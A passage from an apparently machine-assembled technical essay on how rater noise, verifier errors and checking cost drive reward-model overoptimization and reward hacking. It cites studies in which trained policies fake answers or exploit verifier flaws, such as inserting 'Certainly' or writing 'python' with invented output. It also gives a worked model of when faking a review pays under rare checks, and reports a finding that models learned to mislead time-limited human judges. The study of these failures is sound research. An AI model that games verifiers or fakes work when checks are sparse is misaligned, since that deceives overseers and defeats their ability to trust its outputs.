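| Five | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The raters who share errors agree more, but one of them alone is no more useful than a rater with independent errors, and averaging their ratings helps less. A developer who measured a correlation of 0.75 between their ratings would expect three quarters of the score gain to be real, when only half of it is.

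Afrin and Shihab study panels of model judges, but their algebra applies equally to people. They write each judge's error as c + u, where c is common to the panel and u is specific to the judge. The average of J judges has an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while the expected disagreement within the panel is Var(u)(J − 1)/J. Disagreement therefore gives no information about c, the part of the error that averaging can't remove.

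If errors have light tails and average zero for each prompt, choosing the best of K answers overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. This bound doesn't require quality to be normally distributed. For normal errors, v is the variance of the panel's average error. Adding judges reduces v, but never below Var(c), the variance of the error that all judges share.

No statistical method can recover the shared error from the scores alone. If aggressive plans were one point better than previously thought, and the raters' shared error in favor of them were one point smaller, every score and every measure of agreement would stay the same. To tell these two cases apart, the developer needs outside evidence, such as patient outcomes.

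Outside evidence also contains errors. A developer who compares the raters with an imperfect gold score can't distinguish random error in that score from error that all the raters share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors solve this problem, and recommend choosing measures that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

It is hard to tell from preference data whether human raters share harmful biases. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used language models to simulate human raters, but also collected real human preferences. People preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning on these preferences, the average answer had grown from 278 characters to 683. The longer answers may have been more helpful, but the researchers still found invented facts in them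 and could not tell whether training had improved accuracy. If raters overvalue length, their shared taste raises agreement and makes the predicted slope too optimistic.

### What a reward model does with noisy labels

The formula applies when a rater chooses the answer using their own scores, for example when a specialist reads eight plans and picks one. In most training, the scores come from a reward model that learns from thousands of labels. Random errors in those labels partly cancel out, so the reward model can be more accurate than the raters who trained it.

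*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows how much label noise can cancel out. The researchers trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on human ratings after replacing some of the labels with random ones, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The score was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.757 with half the labels random, and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them random. Randomizing half the labels therefore removed only about 28% of the gain over fully random labels. Safety scores held up well, but scores for reasoning and difficult conversations fell more.

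However, a benchmark score does little to predict what happens under optimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained on it, and models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. In an example from Coste and colleagues, where reward models were trained without label noise, the model with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not overoptimize, while others with lower errors did. Held-out comparisons consist of ordinary answers, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that a reward model also has to be reliable for the answers that optimization selects.

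Rater agreement alone can't predict the slope for a reward model, because the remaining error depends on the number of labels as well as their noise. If a feature only weakly predicts which answer is better, flipping a share f of the labels at random multiplies its apparent effect by 1 − 2f and leaves the random variation about the same. Estimating the effect equally well then takes 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels, which is 4 times as many when f is 25% and about 11 times when f is 35%. A million labels from raters with a correlation of 0.5 could easily train a better reward model than a thousand labels from raters with a correlation of 0.9.

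A specialist who misjudges one plan by chance is unlikely to misjudge the next one in the same way, but a reward model repeats its remaining errors because it applies the same learned formula to every plan. Random errors in the labels can therefore become systematic errors in the reward model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes reward models as memorizing erroneous patterns in noisy data. If flipped labels happen to favor plans with many instructions, the reward model may learn to score such plans higher, and a policy can then exploit this in every plan it writes.

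### How noise can cause a decline

An invented example shows how this affects the gold curve. Let x be how well a plan treats the patient and y be how many instructions it contains, both measured in standard deviations from the average plan. The true value of a plan is x − y²/2. Small deviations from the average number of instructions hardly matter, but large ones do harm.

Among ordinary plans, more instructions are as likely to help as to hurt, so the best linear reward model would be x alone. A model trained on a limited set of labels will instead learn something like x + ey, where e is an estimation error. Optimization then moves the average plan e units in y for every unit in x. If x and y are independent and normally distributed, and the policy changes only their averages, the KL divergence is (x² + y²)/2.

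If e is 0.5 with clean labels, gold reward peaks when x is 4 and y is 2, with a gain of 2 at 10 nats. Flipping a quarter of the labels doubles the typical size of e, because the effective number of labels falls to a quarter. If e rises to 1, gold reward peaks when x and y are both 1, with a gain of only 0.5 at 1 nat.

Writing d for the square root of KL divergence, both curves have the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, d(α − βd):

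| Labels | α | β | Peak gain | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.26 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 10 nats |
| A quarter flipped | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 nat |

Label noise reduces α by about a fifth but more than doubles β. Gao and colleagues interpret β as extremal Goodhart, which would make most of the damage from noisy labels extremal.

This result depends on extra instructions eventually doing harm. If they never had any effect, noise would only flatten the curve, as the mapping predicts. The example also shows a decline with clean labels, because a finite set of labels leaves some estimation error even when every label is correct. This could be one reason gold reward declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used labels without noise.

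### Experiments that change only the noise

*AlpacaFarm* contains the clearest test. The researchers collected preferences from simulated raters on answers to 10,000 instructions, then flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels and trained a reward model on each version. They used each reward model to select answers by best-of-n and measured how often the simulated raters, with no labels flipped, preferred those answers to a reference model's.

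With clean labels, this win rate kept rising as n increased. With 25% of the labels flipped, it rose and then fell, and overoptimization generally increased with more flips. The raters, the instructions and the starting policy were the same throughout, so the flips must have caused the decline. This contradicts the prediction that noise only flattens the curve.

The size of the dataset may explain why the effect was so strong. By the earlier rule, flipping 25% of 10,000 labels leaves the equivalent of about 2,500 clean ones, and flipping 35% leaves about 900. Gao and colleagues found that, in their own setting, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization. If noise acts mainly by reducing the effective amount of data, it should lower the peak in gold reward and worsen the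 decline that follows, as it did in this experiment.

The researchers also varied disagreement without adding random flips. They built a pool of 13 simulated raters by giving three language models different prompts. They told one rater to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. When this pool labeled the data, the win rate kept rising with n. It also kept rising when a single, highly consistent GPT-4 rater supplied the labels, but not when the researchers flipped some of that rater's labels.

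A new judgment differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time for the single GPT-4 rater, 26% for the pool, 35% for human raters and 43% for the pool with flips. Win rates fell after further optimization only on labels from the last two. This could mean that differences between raters' standards are harmless and only random error causes a decline, but it also fits a threshold somewhere between 26% and 35% disagreement, whatever the source.

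An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the same rater judge the same pair twice. A rater who always favors cautious plans will repeat the verdict, while one who made a random error often won't. Developers usually report agreement between different raters, which doesn't distinguish a consistent preference from a random error.

Coste and colleagues found a similar effect when they followed the design of Gao and colleagues with open models. They trained reward models on comparisons for 46,000 prompts and, in one condition, flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They used the noisy labels to reproduce the earlier overoptimization curves for best-of-n, because the decline was difficult to see otherwise. Their search went up to 12,500 draws, or about 8.4 nats, so a decline with clean labels could still have appeared with more draws.

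They then tried averaging five reward models. Under best-of-n, the average did not overoptimize with clean labels, but it did with noisy ones. The five models learned from the same flipped labels and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, so they shared many of the same mistakes. Averaging them therefore removed less of the noise than averaging five raters should.

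According to a formula from Afrin and Shihab, J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2. Collecting new labels from more raters reduces random error, but training more reward models on the same labels leaves much of it in place.

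Some of the error differed between the models. Coste and colleagues prevented the decline under best-of-n by using the lowest of the five scores, or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. With noisy labels, the models disagreed more from the start, and reinforcement learning against their average increased the variance of their scores by about 2.5 times. Disagreement between reward models was therefore some warning of overoptimization, though mistakes that all the models share don't cause disagreement.

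### Noise with more data

Aouad and colleagues tested noise with much larger datasets. For the noisy condition, they chose each label at random. The larger an answer's lead in gold reward, the more likely it was to be labelled the better one. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. They kept the initial models, the order of the comparisons and the test answers the same.

They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). This peak grew roughly as √(log M) with both clean and noisy labels, as their formula predicts. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For the proxy with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. They tested the largest proxy only with clean labels.

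These percentages measure how closely the peaks follow a curve, not how high they are. Each condition has its own fitted intercept and slope, so noise could halve every peak without changing the fit. The paper plots gold reward with clean and noisy labels, but neither its main text nor its appendix gives a figure for how much noise lowers the peak. The experiment shows that adding labels keeps helping despite the noise, but not how many are needed to offset it.

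Their theory doesn't settle this either. It proves that the loss from noise vanishes as comparisons accumulate, but the guarantee is very weak at realistic dataset sizes. If the noise scale equals the standard deviation of gold reward, the bound for 300,000 comparisons allows a loss of more than 30,000 standard deviations. The proof also relies on comparing every pair in a set of answers, so 300,000 comparisons would cover 774 answers, each compared 773 times. In the experiment, each answer was compared only once, so errors could cancel out only if the reward model generalized across similar answers.

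The harm from noise also depends on which labels are wrong. Aouad and colleagues mostly changed labels on close calls, where the worse answer is almost as good as the better one. *AlpacaFarm* and Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, even when the answers differed greatly in quality. Human errors probably fall more often on close calls, since *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that ambiguous prompts tend to draw more disagreement. Experiments with random flips may therefore overstate the harm from human disagreement at the same rate.

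Disagreement on close calls can be useful. If 55% of specialists prefer plan A to plan B and 95% prefer plan C to plan B, the percentages suggest that C is better than A. If every specialist had labeled both comparisons correctly, the labels would show only that A and C are both better than B. Reward models trained on comparisons use such differences in agreement to estimate how much better one answer is than another.

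Label noise lowers the slope of the gold curve in the simple formula, and in experiments with a fixed amount of data it can also make the curve decline. Rater disagreement predicts regressional Goodhart well when individual raters select the answers and their errors are independent. For a reward model, the same disagreement can lead to a mild loss or an early collapse, depending on how many labels there are and whether the errors fall on close comparisons.

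## When do checking errors do more harm than random noise?

The automatic verifier used in RLVR also makes errors. It sometimes accepts a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejects a right one (a false negative).

One part of the diabetes task, calculating a patient's insulin dose, suits this kind of training because it has a single right answer under a given set of rules. A program can compare the policy's answer with a key, but it might reject "7½ units" because the key lists "7.5", or accept a wrong dose because it reads the wrong number in the answer.

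### How random errors slow training

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and an accepted answer earns a reward of 1. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong answers earn 0.3. The gap between them is

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0.

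Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the expected reward as J times the true reward, plus the false-positive rate. In the example, J is 0.6 and the false-positive rate is 0.3, so the expected reward is 0.9 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The 0.3 added to both doesn't affect what the policy learns, because training depends on how the answers' rewards compare. For example, a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws several answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation.

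This works even when most of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 5% of the policy's answers are right, 86% of the answers the example verifier accepts will be wrong. Training still favors right answers, because a right answer is three times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how fast this happens under GRPO. In their simplest case, the share of wrong answers to a problem, p, changes at the rate

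dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction of learning. If half the answers are right, J/σ is 1.22 for the example verifier and 2 for a perfect one, so the share of wrong answers falls 61% as fast. It still falls toward zero, and Rad and colleagues summarize the effect of noise as "rate, not fate".

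Now suppose the verifier accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. This could happen if careful answers tend to use a format that the verifier can't read. J is then −0.1, and wrong answers become more common as training continues.

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions on a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs. They ran each program against tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, it solved 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% with a J of 0.7, and 13.4% with a J of 0. With a J of −0.1, it solved 0.16%.

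The noisy runs with positive J were still behind the clean run when training stopped, and the researchers don't claim to know where they would have ended. Their theory also has an exception for training with a penalty on KL divergence. That training settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, so a smaller J leaves the policy permanently less accurate.

J doesn't fully determine the speed either. With a J of 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. Rad and colleagues relate this difference to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their late-stage rates favor a verifier that never rejects right answers, the opposite of what they observed. The early stage explains the result better. With only false negatives, rewards are rare at that stage and always go to right answers, so they stand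 out more than when false positives make rewards common and most go to wrong answers. When 12.8% of answers are right, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives.

Cai and colleagues show how to correct for random errors when a developer knows their rates. The developer subtracts the false-positive rate from the reward and divides the result by J, which in the example gives an accepted answer 1.17 and a rejected one −0.5. Right answers then average 1 and wrong answers 0. But a small J magnifies the noise. When J is 0.1, the rewards for accepted and rejected answers are 10 points apart.

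Another version of the correction needs only the false-negative rate, which is 0.1 here. It gives accepted answers a weight of 0.1 and rejected answers a weight of −0.9, so the average weight is 0 for right answers and −0.6 for wrong ones. The policy moves in the correct direction, but more slowly. Both versions assume that the verifier's errors don't depend on the answer's content. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, since certain phrases make some verifiers more likely to accept a wrong answer.

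### How much random noise a coding model tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the harm from noise in more detail. They trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 problems from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks with three tests each. Each time a problem came up, the model wrote 16 programs, and the researchers made a new random draw with a fixed probability of reversing every test result for all 16.

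They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems without noise. The clean runs averaged 0.890 on a scale where 1 means passing every test. Noise rates from 5% to 20% lowered the score by less than 1 point on average, where a point is 0.01. The drop was 1.4 points at 25% noise and 2.0 at 30%. The best score during training was 8 points lower at 40% noise and 30 points lower at 50%.

Plesner and colleagues warn against treating these averages as a safe threshold. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 points. That interval reflects only the variation between training runs, and results could differ on another set of 90 problems.

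The kind of noise also helped. Reversing every result in a group exactly reverses the comparisons between its 16 programs. At 20% noise, the policy gets the correct push 80% of the time and the opposite push 20% of the time, which averages to 0.6 of the push it would get without noise. This average equals J, but the errors are unusually concentrated, because four groups out of five contain none.

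When the researchers reversed the results of individual programs instead, 10% noise lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. The same noise rate applied to whole groups lowered it only to 0.891, although J is 0.8 in both cases. A likely reason is that 10% noise on individual programs leaves only 19% of groups free of errors, so most comparisons mix correct verdicts with false ones. The experiment with individual programs had only two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

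Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. This pattern of overoptimization occurred without added random noise. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the programs that would pass, which suggests that the smaller one accepted too many that would fail. Each judge was used in only one run, so the comparison can't show which errors were responsible.

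### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added specific errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They call an error random if its chance of occurring depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on the content, such as whether a particular word appears, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

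The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps and then measured how often a single attempt gave the right answer:

| Verifier during training | Qwen, % right | OLMo, % right |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
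| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives mostly just delayed the policy's improvement, which proceeded as usual once the policy learned to avoid the format that the verifier rejected. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

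Systematic false positives were much more harmful. When the verifier accepted nearly right answers, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so accuracy stopped improving once those differences had almost disappeared. Accuracy plateaued in a similar way when the verifier rewarded answers that began with "Certainly". The policy learned to add the word to answers that were otherwise mostly sound, and right answers then earned no more than wrong ones.

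Performance collapsed with "python". The policy wrote a program instead of just inserting the word into its usual working, then made up the output without running it. In one example, the model reported −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637.

The theory of random error can't account for this collapse. It predicts a collapse only when J is negative, but the "python" verifier accepts every right answer, so its J can fall to 0 but no lower. The theory fails here because it assumes every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance.

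Suppose a tenth of the answers use Python, and 5% of those are right, compared with 20% of the rest. The verifier accepts every Python answer but accepts other answers only when they are right. J starts at 0.88, yet switching to Python is the easiest way to earn more reward. If every answer used Python, accuracy would fall from 18.5% to 5%.

The outcome also depends on the policy. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python" during training, so it never triggered the error and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

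When the researchers used a perfect verifier at every tenth step, learning with the milder errors was delayed but no longer plateaued. For "python", they had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the policies usually kept the rewarded word or habit and learned to combine it with correct working.

### The same error rate with different results

Three hypothetical programs check insulin doses. Each judges 1,000 answers, half of them right, and makes 50 mistakes. All three therefore agree with a specialist 95% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 and a J of 0.90. The last column is calculated as if half the answers were still right after training, so it shows only how each program's own performance changes.

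| The 50 mistakes | What the policy can learn | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers at random | Nothing that triggers or avoids them | 95% |
| Accepts wrong answers that cite a guideline | To cite a guideline every time | 50% |
| Rejects right answers that use fractions | To use decimals every time | 100% |

An initial error rate of 5% stays at 5% in one case, rises to 50% in another and falls to zero in the third. The initial scores give no indication of which will happen.

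Egashira and colleagues tested errors of about this size by choosing three-word phrases that OLMo already used and accepting any answer that contained one. They found that the result depended mainly on how often the phrase appeared before training and on its "conditional advantage". This measure is positive when answers containing the phrase are more accurate than other answers to the same problem, and negative when they are less accurate.

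| Phrase accepted | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Two phrases that each appeared in about 5% of answers had different effects. OLMo stopped writing "let me verify", which tended to accompany wrong answers, and learned about as well as with a perfect verifier. It wrote "add the first" more and more, because the phrase tended to accompany right answers, and accuracy then stalled. Accepting 20% of wrong answers at random did less harm than "add the first", even though the error was four times as common, and left OLMo at 89.7% accuracy in a longer run.

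When a phrase was rare, the error was worse if the phrase was correlated with right answers, because ordinary learning then spread the phrase. A correlation with wrong answers was more dangerous for common phrases. "Reason step by" was common enough for the policy to learn it before it learned better arithmetic, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem.

Removing errors can even increase the harm. Egashira and colleagues narrowed a verifier that accepted nearly right answers so that it accepted them only on one side of the correct value. The narrower verifier made strictly fewer mistakes, but the policies trained on it did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors lead the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

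### When wrong answers take over the accepted ones

A developer would like to notice this process during training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. They track the hacked share, q, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong.

If q grows, the policy can become overoptimized. Suppose the verifier at first accepts 50% of answers, and a fifth of those are hacks, so 40% of all answers are right. Later it accepts 60%, and two fifths of those are hacks. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, but the share of right answers has fallen from 40% to 36%.

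Moya and colleagues derive when q grows. They use its log-odds, z = log(q/(1 − q)), which rises whenever q does. Write p for the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. (In the formula of Rad and colleagues, p was the share of wrong answers.) For each group of answers, let s be the change to the model's parameters that raises the group's probability fastest, with G for right answers, H for hacks and N for rejected answers. Then

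dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_G|²]

The first term in the brackets covers what the policy learns from right answers. It is positive if the changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones also make hacks more likely than right answers. For example, learning to write confident, well-organized dose calculations might boost invented calculations more than real ones. The term is negative if learning to be right moves the policy away from hacks.

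The second term is what the policy learns from hacks. It is never negative, and it grows with q because a larger share of the reward comes from hacks. If the first term is −1 and |s_H − s_G|² is 4, the hacked share shrinks when q is below 0.25 and grows when q is above it. So the same verifier can be harmless for one policy and harmful for another that starts with more hacks.

Moya and colleagues found this kind of dependence in a small simulation. When hacks initially made up 10% of the accepted answers, accuracy improved along with the reward. With 30%, accuracy improved and then declined, and with 50% it declined throughout.

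They also prove that this failure can't be detected from the training records alone. The records contain the problems, the answers, the verdicts and everything computed from them, such as the size of each update. Suppose that in one world every accepted answer is right, and in another some are wrong. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, training proceeds identically and produces the same records. An alarm based only on the records would therefore go off equally often in both worlds. For the same reason, no automatic adjustment based on the records alone can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing right answers.

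People can still notice a hack despite this proof. Someone who reads the "python" answers would see that the output doesn't match the sum, but only by using knowledge of arithmetic that the verdicts don't contain. A developer therefore needs some independent source of information about which answers are right.

In one test, a small language model had to replace a string of digits according to certain rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each problem came with a hint that had the right ending but the wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. When the researchers properly checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers were right. They had deliberately prepared the model with equal numbers of hacks and right answers, so the result shows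 how far hacking can go but not how often it happens.

### How general these results are

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and similarly conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Some of the cases they review involve real verifiers rather than artificially planted words. In work by Zhao and colleagues, a policy trained against a language-model judge learned to begin its answers with "Thought Process:" and eventually did so in 94% of its outputs. In work by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

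Not every systematic error leads to this. A policy can't trigger an error that depends on the problem, such as a wrong entry in the answer key. When Zhu and Kang replaced correct entries with a model's own wrong answers, the drop in scores on mathematics benchmarks grew gradually, from 1.5 points with 10% of the entries replaced to 9.8 points with all of them replaced. Zhang and colleagues found that incomplete tests on MBPP inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

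The review also shows that random error doesn't always just slow training. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data with a penalty on KL divergence, and random flips lowered final accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of this loss may have come from leaving out clipping, a common limit on the size of each update, since restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points. The penalty could explain some of the rest, because under the theory of Rad and colleagues it makes final accuracy depend on J.

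Models also differ in ways that J doesn't explain. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, one Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without flips. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning when J is 0.4. Shao and colleagues gave a Qwen model random rewards, so J was 0, but its score on the same benchmark still rose by 21 points. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have already seen the test questions, or the training method may have strengthened habits it already had.

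Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical, so the evidence is narrow. The difference between random errors and errors that a policy can trigger is fairly well supported, because it has appeared with several kinds of verifier. How much random noise training can tolerate is much less certain.

### What an agreement score misses

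An agreement score averages over the answers that someone happened to collect. It counts false positives and false negatives equally, although they can have opposite effects on training. It also doesn't show whether the mistakes share a feature that the policy could learn to produce.

The mapping pairs label noise with regressional Goodhart. For a program, the closest equivalent to disagreement between raters is getting different verdicts when it is run twice on the same answer. The "python" verifier would return the same verdict both times, so its label noise would be zero. The mapping would then predict no regressional loss and would not indicate any other problem, yet this verifier did more damage than any other in the experiment.

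Egashira and colleagues also tried a less consistent version of the verifier, which accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time. Two runs of this verifier would disagree on half of those answers, so it is noisier by the usual measure. But those answers now earned only half as much reward on average as right answers, the policy stopped exploiting the error, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

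## Does a high cost of checking forecast adversarial exploitation?

The less consistent "python" verifier did little damage because answers that exploited its error earned, on average, only half as much reward as right answers. The same reasoning applies to a developer who can check only some of a policy's answers. The mapping pairs checking cost with adversarial Goodhart because developers run a proper check rarely, or replace it with a shallow one, when it is expensive, and answers that only look right then earn reward.

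### When faking pays

Suppose a diabetes plan has to include a review of how the patient's drugs interact. A policy that attempts the review honestly succeeds 60% of the time and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, the policy marks the review as incomplete and earns 0. The policy can also fake the review by writing that it found no problems. A fake looks the same as a real review, so it also earns 1 unless a specialist checks it, in which case it earns 0.

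The developer has a budget of $1 per answer, and a full check costs c dollars. If the developer chooses answers to check at random, each has a probability p = 1/c of a check. Honest work earns 0.6 on average and faking earns 1 − p, so faking pays when

1 − p > 0.6

If a check costs $2, the developer can check half the answers, so faking earns 0.5 and honest work pays better. If a check costs $10, faking earns 0.9. Faking pays better than honest work once a check costs more than $2.50.

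A penalty raises this threshold. If a fake that fails a check loses F points instead of earning 0, faking earns 1 − p − pF on average. Honest work still earns 0.6, so faking earns more when c is above 2.5(1 + F).

| Cost of a check | Share of answers checked | Faking earns, no penalty | Faking earns, penalty of 1 | Faking earns, penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
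| $5 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| $10 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| $100 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

When a check costs $10, any penalty above 3 gives honest work a higher expected reward than faking. When a check costs $100, the penalty has to exceed 39, and it would rarely apply. A policy could write 50 fakes and still have a 60% chance of avoiding every check, and by then training would have made faking more common.

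Whether a policy gains by faking depends on how often its honest work succeeds, as well as on the price of a check. If honest work succeeds with probability h, faking has a higher expected reward than honest work when c is above (1 + F)/(1 − h). Without a penalty, the threshold is $10 for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, but only $1.25 for one that succeeds 20% of the time. Training also changes h, so it matters when the policy first produces a fake. If a check costs $10, a policy that reaches 95% before its first fake gains nothing by faking, but one that produces a fake while it still succeeds 60% of the time will shift toward faking and then get less practice at the real task.

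The model assumes that honest failures are easy to see. If a failed review also looked right until a specialist checked it, honest work would earn 1 − 0.4p, which is always more than the 1 − p from faking. But the difference would be only 0.06 at $10 and 0.006 at $100, so the reward would barely favor doing the work properly.

The developer could instead spend the $1 on a shallow check of every answer. If this check catches half of the fakes that the policy currently writes, faking earns 0.5 on average, the same as with random full checks at $2 each. But the policy can learn which fakes the shallow check always misses, whereas it can't change its chance of a random check. The shallow check's error is therefore systematic. The fakes it misses earn 1 every time, so faking is worthwhile however much a full check costs.

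Rare checks can also affect answers that nobody checks. In one experiment, Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of the accepted answers, so the inspection model would predict that a fake earns 0.75. But they used the results to correct the whole direction of training, as well as to withhold reward from the answers they caught.

### A cheaper verifier and a costlier one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a cheap verifier with a more expensive one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and a language model checked which criteria Qwen's answer met.

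The cheaper verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The costlier one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92.1% in both fields. The panel also scored answers during training, but the model was not trained on those scores, so they served as the gold reward.

With the cheaper verifier, proxy reward rose sharply in both fields, while gold reward rose much less and then leveled off. In the medical run, gold reward peaked at about step 250 and then began to fall while proxy reward was still rising. With the more expensive verifier, the two rewards stayed close together throughout.

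Mahmoud and colleagues also measured an "exploitation rate" every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous measurement and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

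Before training, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical judgments were false positives. Its exploitation rate was much higher from the start because that rate covers only new credit, where training has the most effect.

On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the medical policy trained with the cheap verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other medical policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

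These results support the mechanism behind the pairing, since spending more on verification reduced exploitation. They don't show that a task's checking cost forecasts exploitation, because both runs used the same task. Properly checking a medical answer would have cost the same in each, and only the amount spent on checking differed.

Price is also an imperfect guide to a verifier's accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller version of the costlier verifier, agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, while a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters agreed on only 61.9%. A developer could therefore avoid much of the error by choosing a better verifier of similar size. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the gap between policies.

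### People with limited time

In an older study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge, in limited time, answers that language models wrote before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each answer about a long passage, and 10 programming students had ten minutes for each program. The researchers scored these judgments against verdicts from people without a time limit or, for programs, against the results of an average of 34 tests.

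The time-limited judges made more errors after the model's training in every case. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Errors before | Errors after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgments made without a time limit | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
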